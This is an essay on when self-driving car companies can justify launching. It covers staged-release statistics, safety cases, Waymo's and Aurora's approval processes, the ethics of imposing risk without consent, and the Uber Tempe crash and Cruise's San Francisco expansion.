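All these methods are better at showing that a car is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. That is a good reason to use them before launch, because the company can fix the flaws they find before the public is exposed to them. But no amount of this testing can measure how often the company's cars crash with nobody at the wheel.

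### A staged release in numbers

A company can measure that crash rate without launching on a large scale. In a staged release, it starts with a small fleet and expands only if the results are good enough.

Suppose a startup has finished its testing and estimates a 70 percent chance that its car has half the human rate of injury crashes, and a 30 percent chance that some undiscovered flaw gives the car twice the human rate. The expected rate is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.95 times the human rate, so the car narrowly meets Koopman and Wagner's condition for a launch.

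The startup runs a pilot of 1 million miles, which would take a hundred cars a little over two months at 150 miles a day each. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about four. The good car would average 1.9 and the bad car 7.5.

The pilot ends with two injury crashes. The chance of exactly k crashes when the average is m is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, which gives 27 percent for the good car and 1.5 percent for the bad one. The new chance that the car is bad is:

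(0.3 × 0.015) / (0.3 × 0.015 + 0.7 × 0.27) ≈ 2 percent

Other results would have led to very different conclusions.

| Injury crashes in the pilot | Chance that the car is the bad one | Expected rate, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pilot | 30% | 95% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 54% |
| 3 | 9% | 63% |
| 4 | 28% | 92% |
| 5 | 61% | 141% |
| 6 | 86% | 179% |

If the car is the bad one, the pilot causes about four more injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If the company had gone straight to 100 million miles, the car would have caused about 377 more.

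Starting small also prevents more crashes on average. Going straight to 100 million miles would prevent only 19 injury crashes on average, because the possible harm from the bad car cancels most of the possible benefit from the good one. The company could instead continue to 100 million miles only if the pilot has two crashes or fewer, and otherwise abandon the car permanently. This rule would reject the good car 29 percent of the time, but it would accept the bad car only 2 percent of the time, and the average number of crashes prevented would rise to about 90.

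The result doesn't depend much on the startup's optimism. A skeptic who began thinking the car was as likely to be bad as good would, after two crashes, put the chance that it was bad at 5 percent. Someone who began 90 percent sure that it was bad would come down to about 34 percent, and could reasonably ask for a second million miles.

The decision to start the pilot is more sensitive to the startup's guess. If the startup had put the chance of a bad car at one in three instead of 30 percent, the expected rate would have equaled the human one, and the car would no longer have met the condition. Engineers can't estimate the chance of an undiscovered flaw that precisely. Koopman and Wagner require a company to expect that its car is safe enough even for a pilot, so a company that wants to start has a strong incentive to lower its guess by a few points. Limiting the size of the pilot protects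 people better than arguing about the guess, because a small pilot does little damage if the guess is wrong.

The example also favors the startup because there are only two possible cars, one four times as dangerous as the other. If one car were 20 percent better than human drivers and the other 20 percent worse, the company would need about 10 million miles, on average, to get equally strong evidence. Mistakenly deploying the worse car would do less harm per mile, but a fleet of 100 cars would need nearly two years to gather that evidence.

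A pilot of this size also provides very little evidence about the worst crashes. Suppose the same 70 and 30 percent chances of a good and a bad car applied to crashes with serious injuries, which human drivers have about 0.21 times per million miles. A pilot with no such crashes would lower the chance of a bad car only from 30 to 24 percent. A pilot with no deaths would hardly change the chance of a car that is bad in that respect. The company has to expand before it knows much about either risk, so it faces the circular problem again at each stage, with a rarer and worse kind of harm.

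Real fleets can take a long time to finish even the first stage. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's autonomous trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026. That is less than half the distance in the example, and heavy trucks on highways need a different human benchmark.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

Before the pilot, the company needs to set out why it expects the car to be safe, usually in a safety case. A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The company divides this into narrower claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Nuclear plants, railways and aircraft makers used safety cases long before driverless cars existed, and some laws now require them.

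Aurora (2022) reported that its safety case for trucks with an operator behind the wheel had about 200 claims. Removing the operator raised the number to almost 500, because nobody in the cab could make up for a fault. Aurora assigns each claim to a team that has to produce the evidence, such as test results from an engineering team or crash procedures from an operations team. Aurora's *Safety case framework development and tailoring* adds that each claim needs evidence about the process as well as the product. For example, a report of what the truck did in a test needs a record of how the staff ran and reviewed the test, so that readers can judge whether to believe the report.

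UL 4600, a standard published in April 2020 for assessing the whole safety case, is the source of the safety performance indicators that Koopman and Wagner rely on. Tying the indicators to claims in the safety case lets engineers correct it after launch. If the company has claimed that its car rarely needs to brake hard, and the rate of hard braking starts to rise, engineers have to find out why, even if the braking prevented a crash each time.

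A safety case makes missing evidence harder to hide, because a claim without any is easy to spot. It doesn't reveal claims that nobody thought to include. It also can't justify more confidence than its evidence supports, and even 500 well-documented claims can't replace a measured crash rate.

### How Waymo and Aurora approve a release

According to Favarò and colleagues, a decision to release new software at Waymo passes through three levels. Each testing method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports how the new version performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before each round of evaluation, so that nobody can choose a target to suit the results.

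Waymo then installs the software in stages across the fleet and in each city, with extra monitoring at first. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that staff compare the cars' performance on the road with the measures on which the approval was based. Waymo therefore gathers the feedback that Koopman and Wagner ask for on every release. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked a whole deployment or restricted one already under way.

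Aurora's Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders and executives, decides whether to approve, restrict or postpone a launch. Aurora requires a finished safety case before it removes the operator, and each approval covers only the stated operating conditions. If the truck fails one of its safety tests, the company resolves the risk, reduces it, or has the board accept it. A finished safety case can therefore contain known risks. That may be reasonable, because no vehicle is free of risk, but outsiders need to know which risks the board accepted.

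### Who marks the company's work

The obvious objection is that the company both writes its own safety case and decides whether it passes. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed standard for how a company should show that it is ready. At Waymo, the people who write the safety case are not the people who developed the methods it describes, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. These checks should catch honest mistakes, but everyone involved still works for Waymo.

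Aurora went further and hired an outside firm, Edge Case, which announced in June 2026 that it had spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case against UL 4600 and other standards. Edge Case examined the structure of the whole case and checked a sample of claims that it selected itself. It concluded that the case was well structured, in line with good practice and actively maintained.

The review is better than none, but its independence is limited. Aurora chose Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though Edge Case states that he has no part in choosing projects or influencing reports. Aurora was also already expanding its driverless network when it commissioned the review. Koopman and Wagner worked for the same firm, then called Edge Case Research, when they proposed positive trust balance. The firm has a commercial interest in safety cases, though this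 doesn't make their argument wrong.

Companies also seldom publish the results that would make them stop. Favarò and colleagues leave out Waymo's targets, and Aurora refers to a "performance bar" without saying where it is set. The pilot shows why this matters. If it ended with five injury crashes, the chance of a bad car would be 61 percent. If managers then decided that three of the crashes were other drivers' fault and shouldn't count, the same calculation would give 2 percent. Leaving out those three would make the comparison with human drivers unfair, but managers could easily make that mistake when a launch is already scheduled.

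Commercial pressure is already visible before launch. Kodiak, another self-driving truck company, publishes the share of its safety case that it considers materially complete. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that the figure for long highway routes rose from 84 percent in February to 93 percent at the end of August. Kodiak's founder said the company expected to finish the safety case and launch before the end of the year, but at the pace of those six months, the last 7 percent would take until January. Most of the remaining work was final verification and validation, which is the work most likely to turn up a reason for delay. Publishing the figure is commendable, but announcing a launch date gives the people who mark the claims complete a reason to hurry.

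The pressure to keep going grows with each stage of a release. Stopping after a pilot means parking 100 cars. By the time the company has driven enough miles to learn about serious injuries, it may have ordered thousands more cars and promised its investors new cities, so it gets the evidence about the worst crashes when that evidence is hardest to act on. A startup can guard against this before its first driverless mile, while it has the least to lose, by publishing the number of crashes at which it will stop, specifying which crashes count, and having someone outside the company count them.

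## Imposing an uncertain risk on people who did not agree to it

A staged release limits how many people a flawed car can hurt, but the company doesn't ask any of them first. When Waymo was preparing its taxi service in Arizona, the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, wanted more evidence that driverless cars were safe "before involuntarily involving human beings in their testing," according to Oxford University Press' *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*. Spelled out, the objection has four premises:

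1. A car launched without confident evidence exposes pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers to a risk of unknown size.
2. They have not agreed to it.
3. Some of them gain nothing from it.
4. Exposing people to a risk on these terms wrongs them, even if the car never touches them.

If all four are true, a company that launches early wrongs people even if its pilot injures no one, just as a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still wronged the people on the road.

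### How large the unknown risk is

For most residents, the risk from a small pilot is tiny. Suppose a startup drives 1 million miles in a city of 500,000 people. Human drivers would cause about 0.0125 deaths over that distance. A car ten times as deadly would cause about 0.11 more, or a one in 4.4 million chance of death for the average resident. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) lists one in 100,000 and one in a million as the most common proposals for a risk of death too small to worry about.

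The average risk is lower than the risk to the people who are most exposed. If half of the extra risk fell on 5,000 people who walk or cycle along the fleet's main routes, each of them would face about one chance in 90,000.

An uncertain risk can be preferable to a known one of the same expected size, although some people think it is worse. The car in the last section's pilot had a 30 percent chance of having twice the human rate of injury crashes, but its expected rate was 95 percent of the human one. On any one day, a pedestrian has the same chance of injury from that car as from a car known to have exactly 95 percent of the human rate. The uncertain car has an advantage because a pilot can show whether it is more dangerous than expected, and the company can withdraw it if it is.

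The uncertain car is also worse because, if its risk turns out to be high, everybody near the fleet faces that risk at the same time, and because the pedestrian has to trust the company's figure of 30 percent. Hansson points out that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk.

His example is a man who checks a revolver, finds it empty and says he knows it isn't loaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse. His evidence hasn't changed, but he now needs to be surer. Likewise, engineers may be sure enough of their car's safety to keep developing it, but not to send it past a school. The comparison is a little unfair to the engineers, since rechecking a car may take a year rather than the seconds it takes to recheck a revolver.

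### Why consent cannot be the only test

Menon and Alexander acknowledge in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* that hardly anyone has consented to the risk from human drivers either. Learners, for example, are more dangerous than most drivers, but nobody asks the people nearby for consent before a driving lesson.

If every risk required the actual consent of everyone exposed to it, anyone could stop other people from driving or a neighbor from heating a house with coal. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates." The people around a robotaxi pilot haven't agreed to it, but that alone can't make the pilot wrong.

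Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts that this works, because reasonable people use different rules for deciding under uncertainty. Someone who goes by the average would accept the startup's car at 95 percent of the human rate. A more cautious person would refuse because of the 30 percent chance of a doubled rate. Hypothetical consent therefore can't settle how sure a company must be, because these two people disagree about that.

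The lack of consent is also an objection to human driving. Sparrow and Howard, philosophers at Monash University, think that people may risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to endanger others who haven't agreed. This is partly why they would eventually ban human driving. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (Bhargava and Berkey, 2016) argues that, under certain conditions, driving yourself would become like driving drunk, and that the main reasons for compulsory vaccination would also support compulsory use of autonomous vehicles. But governments require only vaccines that have already been through trials, so the comparison doesn't help a startup whose car hasn't been through comparable testing.

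### What people get in exchange

Hansson thinks that people have a right not to have others expose them to risk, but that this right can be overridden. Allowing any risk whose total benefit outweighs it would protect people too little, since a company could then endanger cyclists for the convenience of its passengers. But requiring every risk to benefit each person exposed to it would stop nearly all traffic, because a trip across town usually doesn't benefit the strangers it puts at risk.

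Hansson's solution is to let people exchange risks. For example, you may drive past my house because I may drive past yours. People can also exchange different risks, as when the neighbors of two factories each use what the other factory makes. Since such a system could benefit some people greatly and others hardly at all, Hansson also requires it to be fair. Under his final rule, a company may expose someone to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that leaves that person better off.

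The risk that learner drivers impose on others is fairly easy to justify as a mutual exchange, because nearly every driver was once a learner. Pedestrians don't impose a similar risk on a robotaxi company's engineers, so the company can't justify its risk the same way and has to offer pedestrians something else in return.

The best thing the startup could offer people who did not agree to the risk would be safer streets. If its estimate is right, replacing human driving with its cars lowers a pedestrian's expected risk by 5 percent over the miles replaced, even if that pedestrian never takes a ride. But this gain is so small that a few extra miles driven without passengers would cancel it. The startup can also share what it learns. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) argues that companies should share their test data because they use public roads and put the public at risk. Sharing would also reduce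 the danger from several companies running similar tests.

The exchange has to be fair as well as beneficial. Menon and Alexander cite a Singapore study that found that people likely to benefit from autonomous vehicles, such as city dwellers with high incomes, were more willing to accept the risks. A startup that surveys its likely customers will therefore overestimate how many residents accept the exchange. It would do better to ask people who walk through the service area and don't expect to ride.

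### Who should bear the risk

The philosopher Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that if harm has to fall on somebody, it should fall on those who knowingly created the danger rather than on innocent outsiders. In one of his examples, a well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather in a park or crash into a ravine with its user. The user isn't to blame but chose to travel by car knowing that cars are dangerous, so Kauppinen thinks the car should by default protect the sunbather. Because the user's responsibility is slight, he also suggests that the software could divide the risk between them, for example by endangering the user in four out of five such cases and the sunbather in one.

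In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) argue that someone whose car crashes has done nothing that other users haven't done, so all users should share the cost, perhaps through a tax or compulsory insurance. Kauppinen replies that this shows only that the unlucky user isn't to blame, and that it can still be unfair for an outsider to bear the harm.

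Kauppinen's principle puts most of the burden of a launch on the company, which created the risk and expects to profit from it. The company can't take on all of the burden, because pedestrians will still risk being hit. But it can pay for injuries without arguing about fault, and it can have its cars drive slowly near people on foot. It can also carry employees before customers, though this doesn't protect people outside the car.

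Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) point out in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that passengers have a reason to choose cars that protect them whatever the risk to others, which gives makers a commercial reason to build cars that shift risk onto weaker road users. Their software scores each possible path by the total risk to everyone, how evenly it spreads that risk, and the worst harm it could do to anyone. Customers may be less selfish than this suggests, since Krügel found in a representative German survey that people were willing to take some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users.

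Kauppinen's principle could also rule out driverless cars for a long time. Software can't tell a reckless pedestrian from one who has made an innocent mistake, so it may protect the wrong person. Kauppinen concludes that automation would almost certainly save lives, but not necessarily "the right lives." He does not call for a ban, and would accept some unjust harm if such cases were rare enough and the benefits large enough. As another compromise, he considers having humans drive in crowded areas. That would remove most of a city robotaxi's business, which seems a lot to give up to handle a rare kind of crash more fairly.

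### How far a pilot is like a medical trial

Medical researchers also expose people to risks of unknown size. They normally need each participant's informed consent and the approval of an independent committee. They should begin a trial only if experts are unsure which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. They also set rules in advance for stopping the trial early.

*Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) observes that even in the worst of the Covid pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release a vaccine widely and test its safety afterward. The paper argues that companies testing dangerous technology in public should get better informed consent, leave existing safeguards in place, and report harm so that the public knows when an experiment should end. It does not call for randomized trials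 or heavy testing of every product before release.

The comparison with medical trials helps a startup most through equipoise, which is uncertainty about which treatment is better. This uncertainty makes a trial acceptable; it would be wrong to give anyone a new drug that researchers already knew was worse. A car with an expected crash rate just below that of human drivers is close to equipoise, provided that outside experts agree with the estimate. But equipoise justifies only a trial, so it supports a pilot with 100 cars rather than a general release of 5,000.

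Independent review and stopping rules carry over well. A committee from outside the company could approve the pilot, see every crash report and have the power to halt it. London and Danks (2018) argue in *Regulating autonomous vehicles* that no regulatory system can assess a vehicle for vague or unknown contexts, so the committee would have to approve the car for stated operating conditions rather than for driving in general.

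Millar and Heppner's rule against removing existing safeguards is easy to follow in some cases and impossible in others. Uber had switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking in the test car that killed the pedestrian in Tempe, which the rule would have forbidden. Read strictly, the rule would also forbid removing the safety driver, so no driverless pilot could ever start. Under a fairer reading, the pilot should be compared with the ordinary human drivers it replaces, as a new drug is compared with the usual treatment in a trial.

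The comparison fails on individual consent. In one American driving study, the National Academies' *Secondary Driver Consent Form* gave people who shared a participant's car the option to decline to take part and not drive it during the study. A pedestrian can decline a robotaxi pilot only by keeping off the streets where it runs. Putting signs on the cars is worth doing because it would inform people of the test, but it would not obtain their consent.

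Passengers can consent, but tapping "agree" in an app is a weak form of consent. Millar and Heppner describe an experiment published in 2014 in which researchers altered the emotional tone of 689,003 Facebook users' news feeds. The researchers said users had given informed consent by accepting the site's data policy, but critics disputed this.

American rules allow medical researchers to test emergency treatments on patients who are too ill to consent, under strict conditions that include consulting the community and publishing the plans first. A road pilot resembles these trials more than it resembles an ordinary drug trial, because it is impossible to get consent from each person put at risk. However, the emergency patients must stand to benefit directly from the trial, and a cyclist passing a self-driving car may not benefit from the pilot.

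A city can also be consulted as a whole. Reed Mobility's *Ethical Roads* (2023) set out to create a process for developers and regulators to learn what affected communities want from self-driving vehicles. The British government's code of practice for trials gives guidance on openness and engaging the public, according to TRL's *Assuring the Safety of Connected and Automated Vehicle Trials on the Public Highway*.

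A cyclist who opposed the pilot hasn't consented to it, even if the rest of the city approved it. But cities also set speed limits without everyone's consent, and those limits expose objectors to risk too. The important question is whether the city can refuse or change the pilot. If the company has already fixed the launch date and routes, a public meeting only informs people.

### Ten people saved and two killed

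Suppose a launch would save ten people, whom nobody can name in advance, and kill two others who would otherwise have lived. The philosopher Patrick Lin raised the same problem on a national scale, pointing out that if driverless cars halved road deaths, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others.

A consequentialist judges acts by their results and would launch, because eight more people would be alive. Someone who puts rights first would object that the company would kill the two by launching, but would only fail to save the ten by staying off the road. The company didn't put the ten in danger, and if it doesn't launch, human drivers are responsible for those deaths. The two had a right not to be killed, and on this view saving other people, however many, doesn't justify violating that right.

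Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that a state may not sacrifice one person's basic rights for the benefit of others, but they deny that launching self-driving cars does this. In their view, a decision is in your interest if it improves your chances at the time, however it turns out. If a well-informed friend advises you to fly because flying is safer than going by boat, the advice is good even if the plane crashes. Modern glued-in windshields occasionally delay a rescue until somebody bleeds to death, but they make car travel safer for everyone who uses them.

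In a city of a million people, the launch would lower the average resident's chance of dying from 10 in a million to 2 in a million. If everyone's risk fell equally, the two who died would have had as much reason as anyone else to want the launch. This is a good answer to the rights-based objection, because nobody would have to accept a higher risk for the sake of others.

The argument fails if the risk moves from one group to another. Suppose that the ten would all have died in cars, and that the two are among 100,000 residents who never use a car. Their risk from this source rises from zero to 20 in a million, while everyone else's falls. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin agree that such a shift could be a major ethical problem.

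The argument is also harder to apply to a startup because Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin assume that the cars have fewer and less severe accidents than average drivers do. Their reasoning could extend to a car that is only expected to be safer, since what matters to them is a rational expectation, but it would then depend on whether the safety estimate can be trusted. The traveler had good reason to trust the friend's advice about the plane, but would have had less if the friend owned the airline. A startup that estimates the safety of its own cars has a similar financial interest in the result.

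Sparrow and Howard show how consequentialist and Kantian views lead to different safety thresholds. A consequentialist would introduce driverless cars once they were safer than the average driver. But because bad drivers raise the average crash rate, a car that passed this test could still be more dangerous than most drivers. Careful drivers who switched to it would take on extra risk for the benefit of others. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as a means, so a follower of his might wait until the cars were safer than most drivers, or even the best one.

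Sparrow and Howard take the consequentialist side on public policy. They argue that every transport policy puts somebody at risk, and that waiting for the higher standard would endanger many people to spare a few. They also expect engineers to close the gap between the two standards quickly, so the choice wouldn't matter for long.

Their argument is more convincing for a government than for a startup. A government answers to both the ten people the cars would save and the two they would kill, and it has a duty to protect them all. A startup has no special duty to rescue strangers from other people's driving, but it does have a duty not to run them over, so it has a reason to want better evidence than an expectation that it will save more people than it kills. This doesn't justify ignoring the ten, whose deaths would matter as much as those of the two.

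### Precaution, and the risk of waiting

Under the precautionary principle, people should act against a serious threat before anyone has proved it is real. Hansson explains why scientific standards of proof can be wrong for decisions about danger. Scientists expect whoever proposes a new effect to prove it, which keeps mistakes out of textbooks. Treating a car the same way would mean assuming it was harmless until somebody proved otherwise. Hansson thinks it would be irrational, and hard to defend morally, to ignore every warning that falls short of full proof.

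He also rejects the idea that harm nobody can detect doesn't matter. Population studies can reliably detect an increase in risk only if it is about 10 percent or more. A startup's fleet could add to a city's road deaths for years without anyone being able to measure the increase.

For a startup, precaution would mean having to prove that its cars are safe and acting on even weak evidence of danger. In the last section's pilot, a cautious company would stop and investigate after three injury crashes, even though they left only a 9 percent chance that the car was the bad one. It would also ground the fleet after one near miss with a child that its engineers couldn't explain, without waiting to learn how often such near misses happened.

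A stricter version of the principle would forbid any launch until the company had proved its car safe. Companies can't get that proof without driving, so this would keep every new company off the road permanently.

The usual reply is that waiting carries risk too. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that low tolerance for driverless crashes may delay systems that would substantially reduce road risks. This is a serious objection to holding back a whole industry, but a much weaker one to holding back a single startup with a small fleet, which would directly save only a fraction of a life by launching a year sooner.

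The expected number of lives saved also deserves more weight when a decision covers many cases. Hansson notes that averages are then a safe guide. If a seat-belt law lowers the expected number of deaths from 400 to 300, it will almost certainly save about 100 people. But in a single choice between a 0.1 percent chance of killing 50 people and a 10 percent chance of killing one, the first option has half the expected deaths, yet nobody can say that choosing it will save anyone.

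A town with one pilot has more reason to insist on a small first fleet than a national regulator that approves dozens. The regulator can rely on the average safety across its pilots, because the safer cars should make up for the more dangerous ones, while the town's risk depends on the cars in its only pilot.

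## Two launches that ended in failure: Uber and Cruise

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. Both companies later gave up developing driverless taxis. Uber hadn't launched a service before its crash, though people often cite both crashes as examples of launching too soon. Its car was on a test drive with a safety driver at the wheel and no passengers, which is what a cautious company does before it launches. Cruise had been running driverless taxis for two years when its crash happened.

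### Six seconds in Tempe

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the Uber crash from the car's data. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, was approaching at about 44 mph. The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Hard braking at any time in the next 3.5 seconds would have stopped the car short of her.

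| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane and nowhere, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
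| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her previous positions and couldn't calculate how she was moving. It therefore treated her as a new, stationary object each time, although she was walking steadily across the road. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to track her, it predicted that she would travel along her lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even that label would have helped only if the software had kept it long enough to measure her movement, because Uber hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

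Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians to cross the road in the wrong place. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met such people. Its training course used motorized dummies to prepare operators for them. But its engineers had left this danger out of the software, and another 50,000 trips would not have fixed that omission.

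### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for a full second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay because the software often raised false alarms, which would otherwise have made the car brake hard for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

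After the delay, the software could brake at up to 0.71 g, about three-quarters of the car's maximum on that road, but only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, leaving any emergency braking to the operator. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking at 0.71 g as soon as the software recognized the danger would have cut that to about 18 mph, by a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to build up force.

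Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

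Uber fixed most of this within nine months. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, stopped suppressing its own emergency braking, and had the software keep a person's tracking history when their classification changed. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Waiting for these changes would have delayed Uber's testing at 45 mph by less than a year, and probably by much less if it had given them priority.

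### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, two employees rode in each of Uber's test cars. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a tablet. The company told investigators that the change let it run more test cars, and that the tablet had made recording simpler.

Herzberg died about five months later. The car's only operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on a phone. According to the NTSB, Vasquez looked down toward the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Vasquez looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

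Vasquez's record contained no warning signs. Vasquez had finished the three-week training course, driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and earned a reward for good performance in late 2017. A camera filmed the driver's seat throughout, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched the recordings of Vasquez before the crash. Uber seldom checked the videos unless someone reported a problem, yet it caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It should have suspected that many more were doing so.

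Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations handled safety management alongside other duties, without experience in it. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs.

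### What was known before the crash

Uber's test cars had shown signs of trouble for more than a year. Fortune (2018) reported that they ran red lights in San Francisco in December 2016, and that Uber blamed a safety driver until it emerged that the software was responsible. In early March 2017, operators had to take over once every 0.8 miles, according to internal documents described by Morris (2017). A year later, Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles per intervention, while Waymo had reported more than 5,500 in California and General Motors 1,200, according to Business Insider.

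Those figures are a poor ranking of safety, because a company can improve its figure by telling operators to intervene less often. But a gap of more than 400 to 1 is too large to explain that way, so when Uber halved its number of operators, it was depending on them far more than its rivals depended on theirs.

Days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed Uber's leaders to warn that the test cars shouldn't be "hitting things every 15,000 miles," according to *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018). People in the driving study that Goodall used crashed about once every 50,000 miles, counting bumps that did no damage. So Uber's cars were apparently hitting things about three times as often, even with someone in the car to prevent it.

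The official record of the fleet looks better. It lists 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the Uber car. Miller may also have counted damage that happened while people were driving, or scrapes too minor to be recorded.

Managers were also under pressure to show progress. Autofile's *Uber had issues prior to crash* (2018), citing The New York Times, describes a push to meet a year-end goal and impress senior executives. Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal emails about a demonstration ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. In November 2017, a planning document for a year-end demonstration set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard by itself.

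The engineers said their reason was safety, since a sudden stop can surprise the driver behind. Some employees thought the smoother ride was also a motive. The emails show only the order of events, but whatever the motive, Uber began relying on the operator for emergency braking just after it had removed the second operator. Employees also described bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received them and that it had ended the practice.

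### What became of Uber's program

Uber stopped all its road testing the next day. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two operators in each car and a camera that chimed when the driver looked away. Khosrowshahi had told employees "we have screwed up," according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. The company remained publicly committed to self-driving for some time, as Automotive World recounts, but in December 2020 it invested $400 million in Aurora and handed it the unit.

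Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and an Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging the company with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Nearly three years later, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). Vasquez, the backup driver Uber had put in the car to make up for what the software couldn't do, was the only person convicted. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from an Arizona law journal, questions whether anyone can fairly expect a backup driver to respond instantly.

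### How much a safety driver protects people

Uber's mistake was more in how it ran the tests than in testing too early. Companies put safety drivers in test cars because the software is immature. Uber's software, Volvo's braking and the second operator were each supposed to catch the others' failures, but Uber weakened all three within a short time, until safety depended almost entirely on one person's attention.

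Safety drivers tend to get more bored and less attentive as the software improves. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its safety driver misses one mistake in 100. One mistake then gets through every 100,000 miles. If the software improves to one mistake every 10,000 miles, but the bored driver now misses one in ten, the public is no safer. A company could read the falling number of interventions as progress and cut back on supervision, which would make the streets more dangerous.

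Boredom doesn't fully explain the Tempe crash, though. Uber's cars still needed help often, and Vasquez had taken over from the software only 19 minutes earlier, so frequent failures evidently don't guarantee an attentive driver either. A startup that delays its driverless launch to keep testing therefore still puts the public at risk, and it has to monitor its safety drivers closely. Driver monitoring, a second operator and working emergency brakes were all available in 2018, and none required a statistical estimate of how often the car would crash.

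### Cruise's expansion in San Francisco

Cruise began its driverless ride service in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for rides in June 2022. By September 2022 it had permits for Phoenix, was pursuing Austin, and was considering Nashville, Japan and Dubai. General Motors, which owned about 80 percent of the company, told investors that Cruise aimed to deliver its services "as soon as possible," with each expansion conditional on safety.

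Cruise made its public case for safety by comparing its cars with human drivers. In April 2023 it said that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers would have had in similar conditions. It also claimed 92 percent fewer collisions in which its car was the main contributor, and 73 percent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

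A million miles of driving is enough to support a claim about collisions in general but not about serious injuries. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had only about 0.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance. Cruise also chose the human benchmark for its own comparison and judged which collisions its cars had mainly caused.

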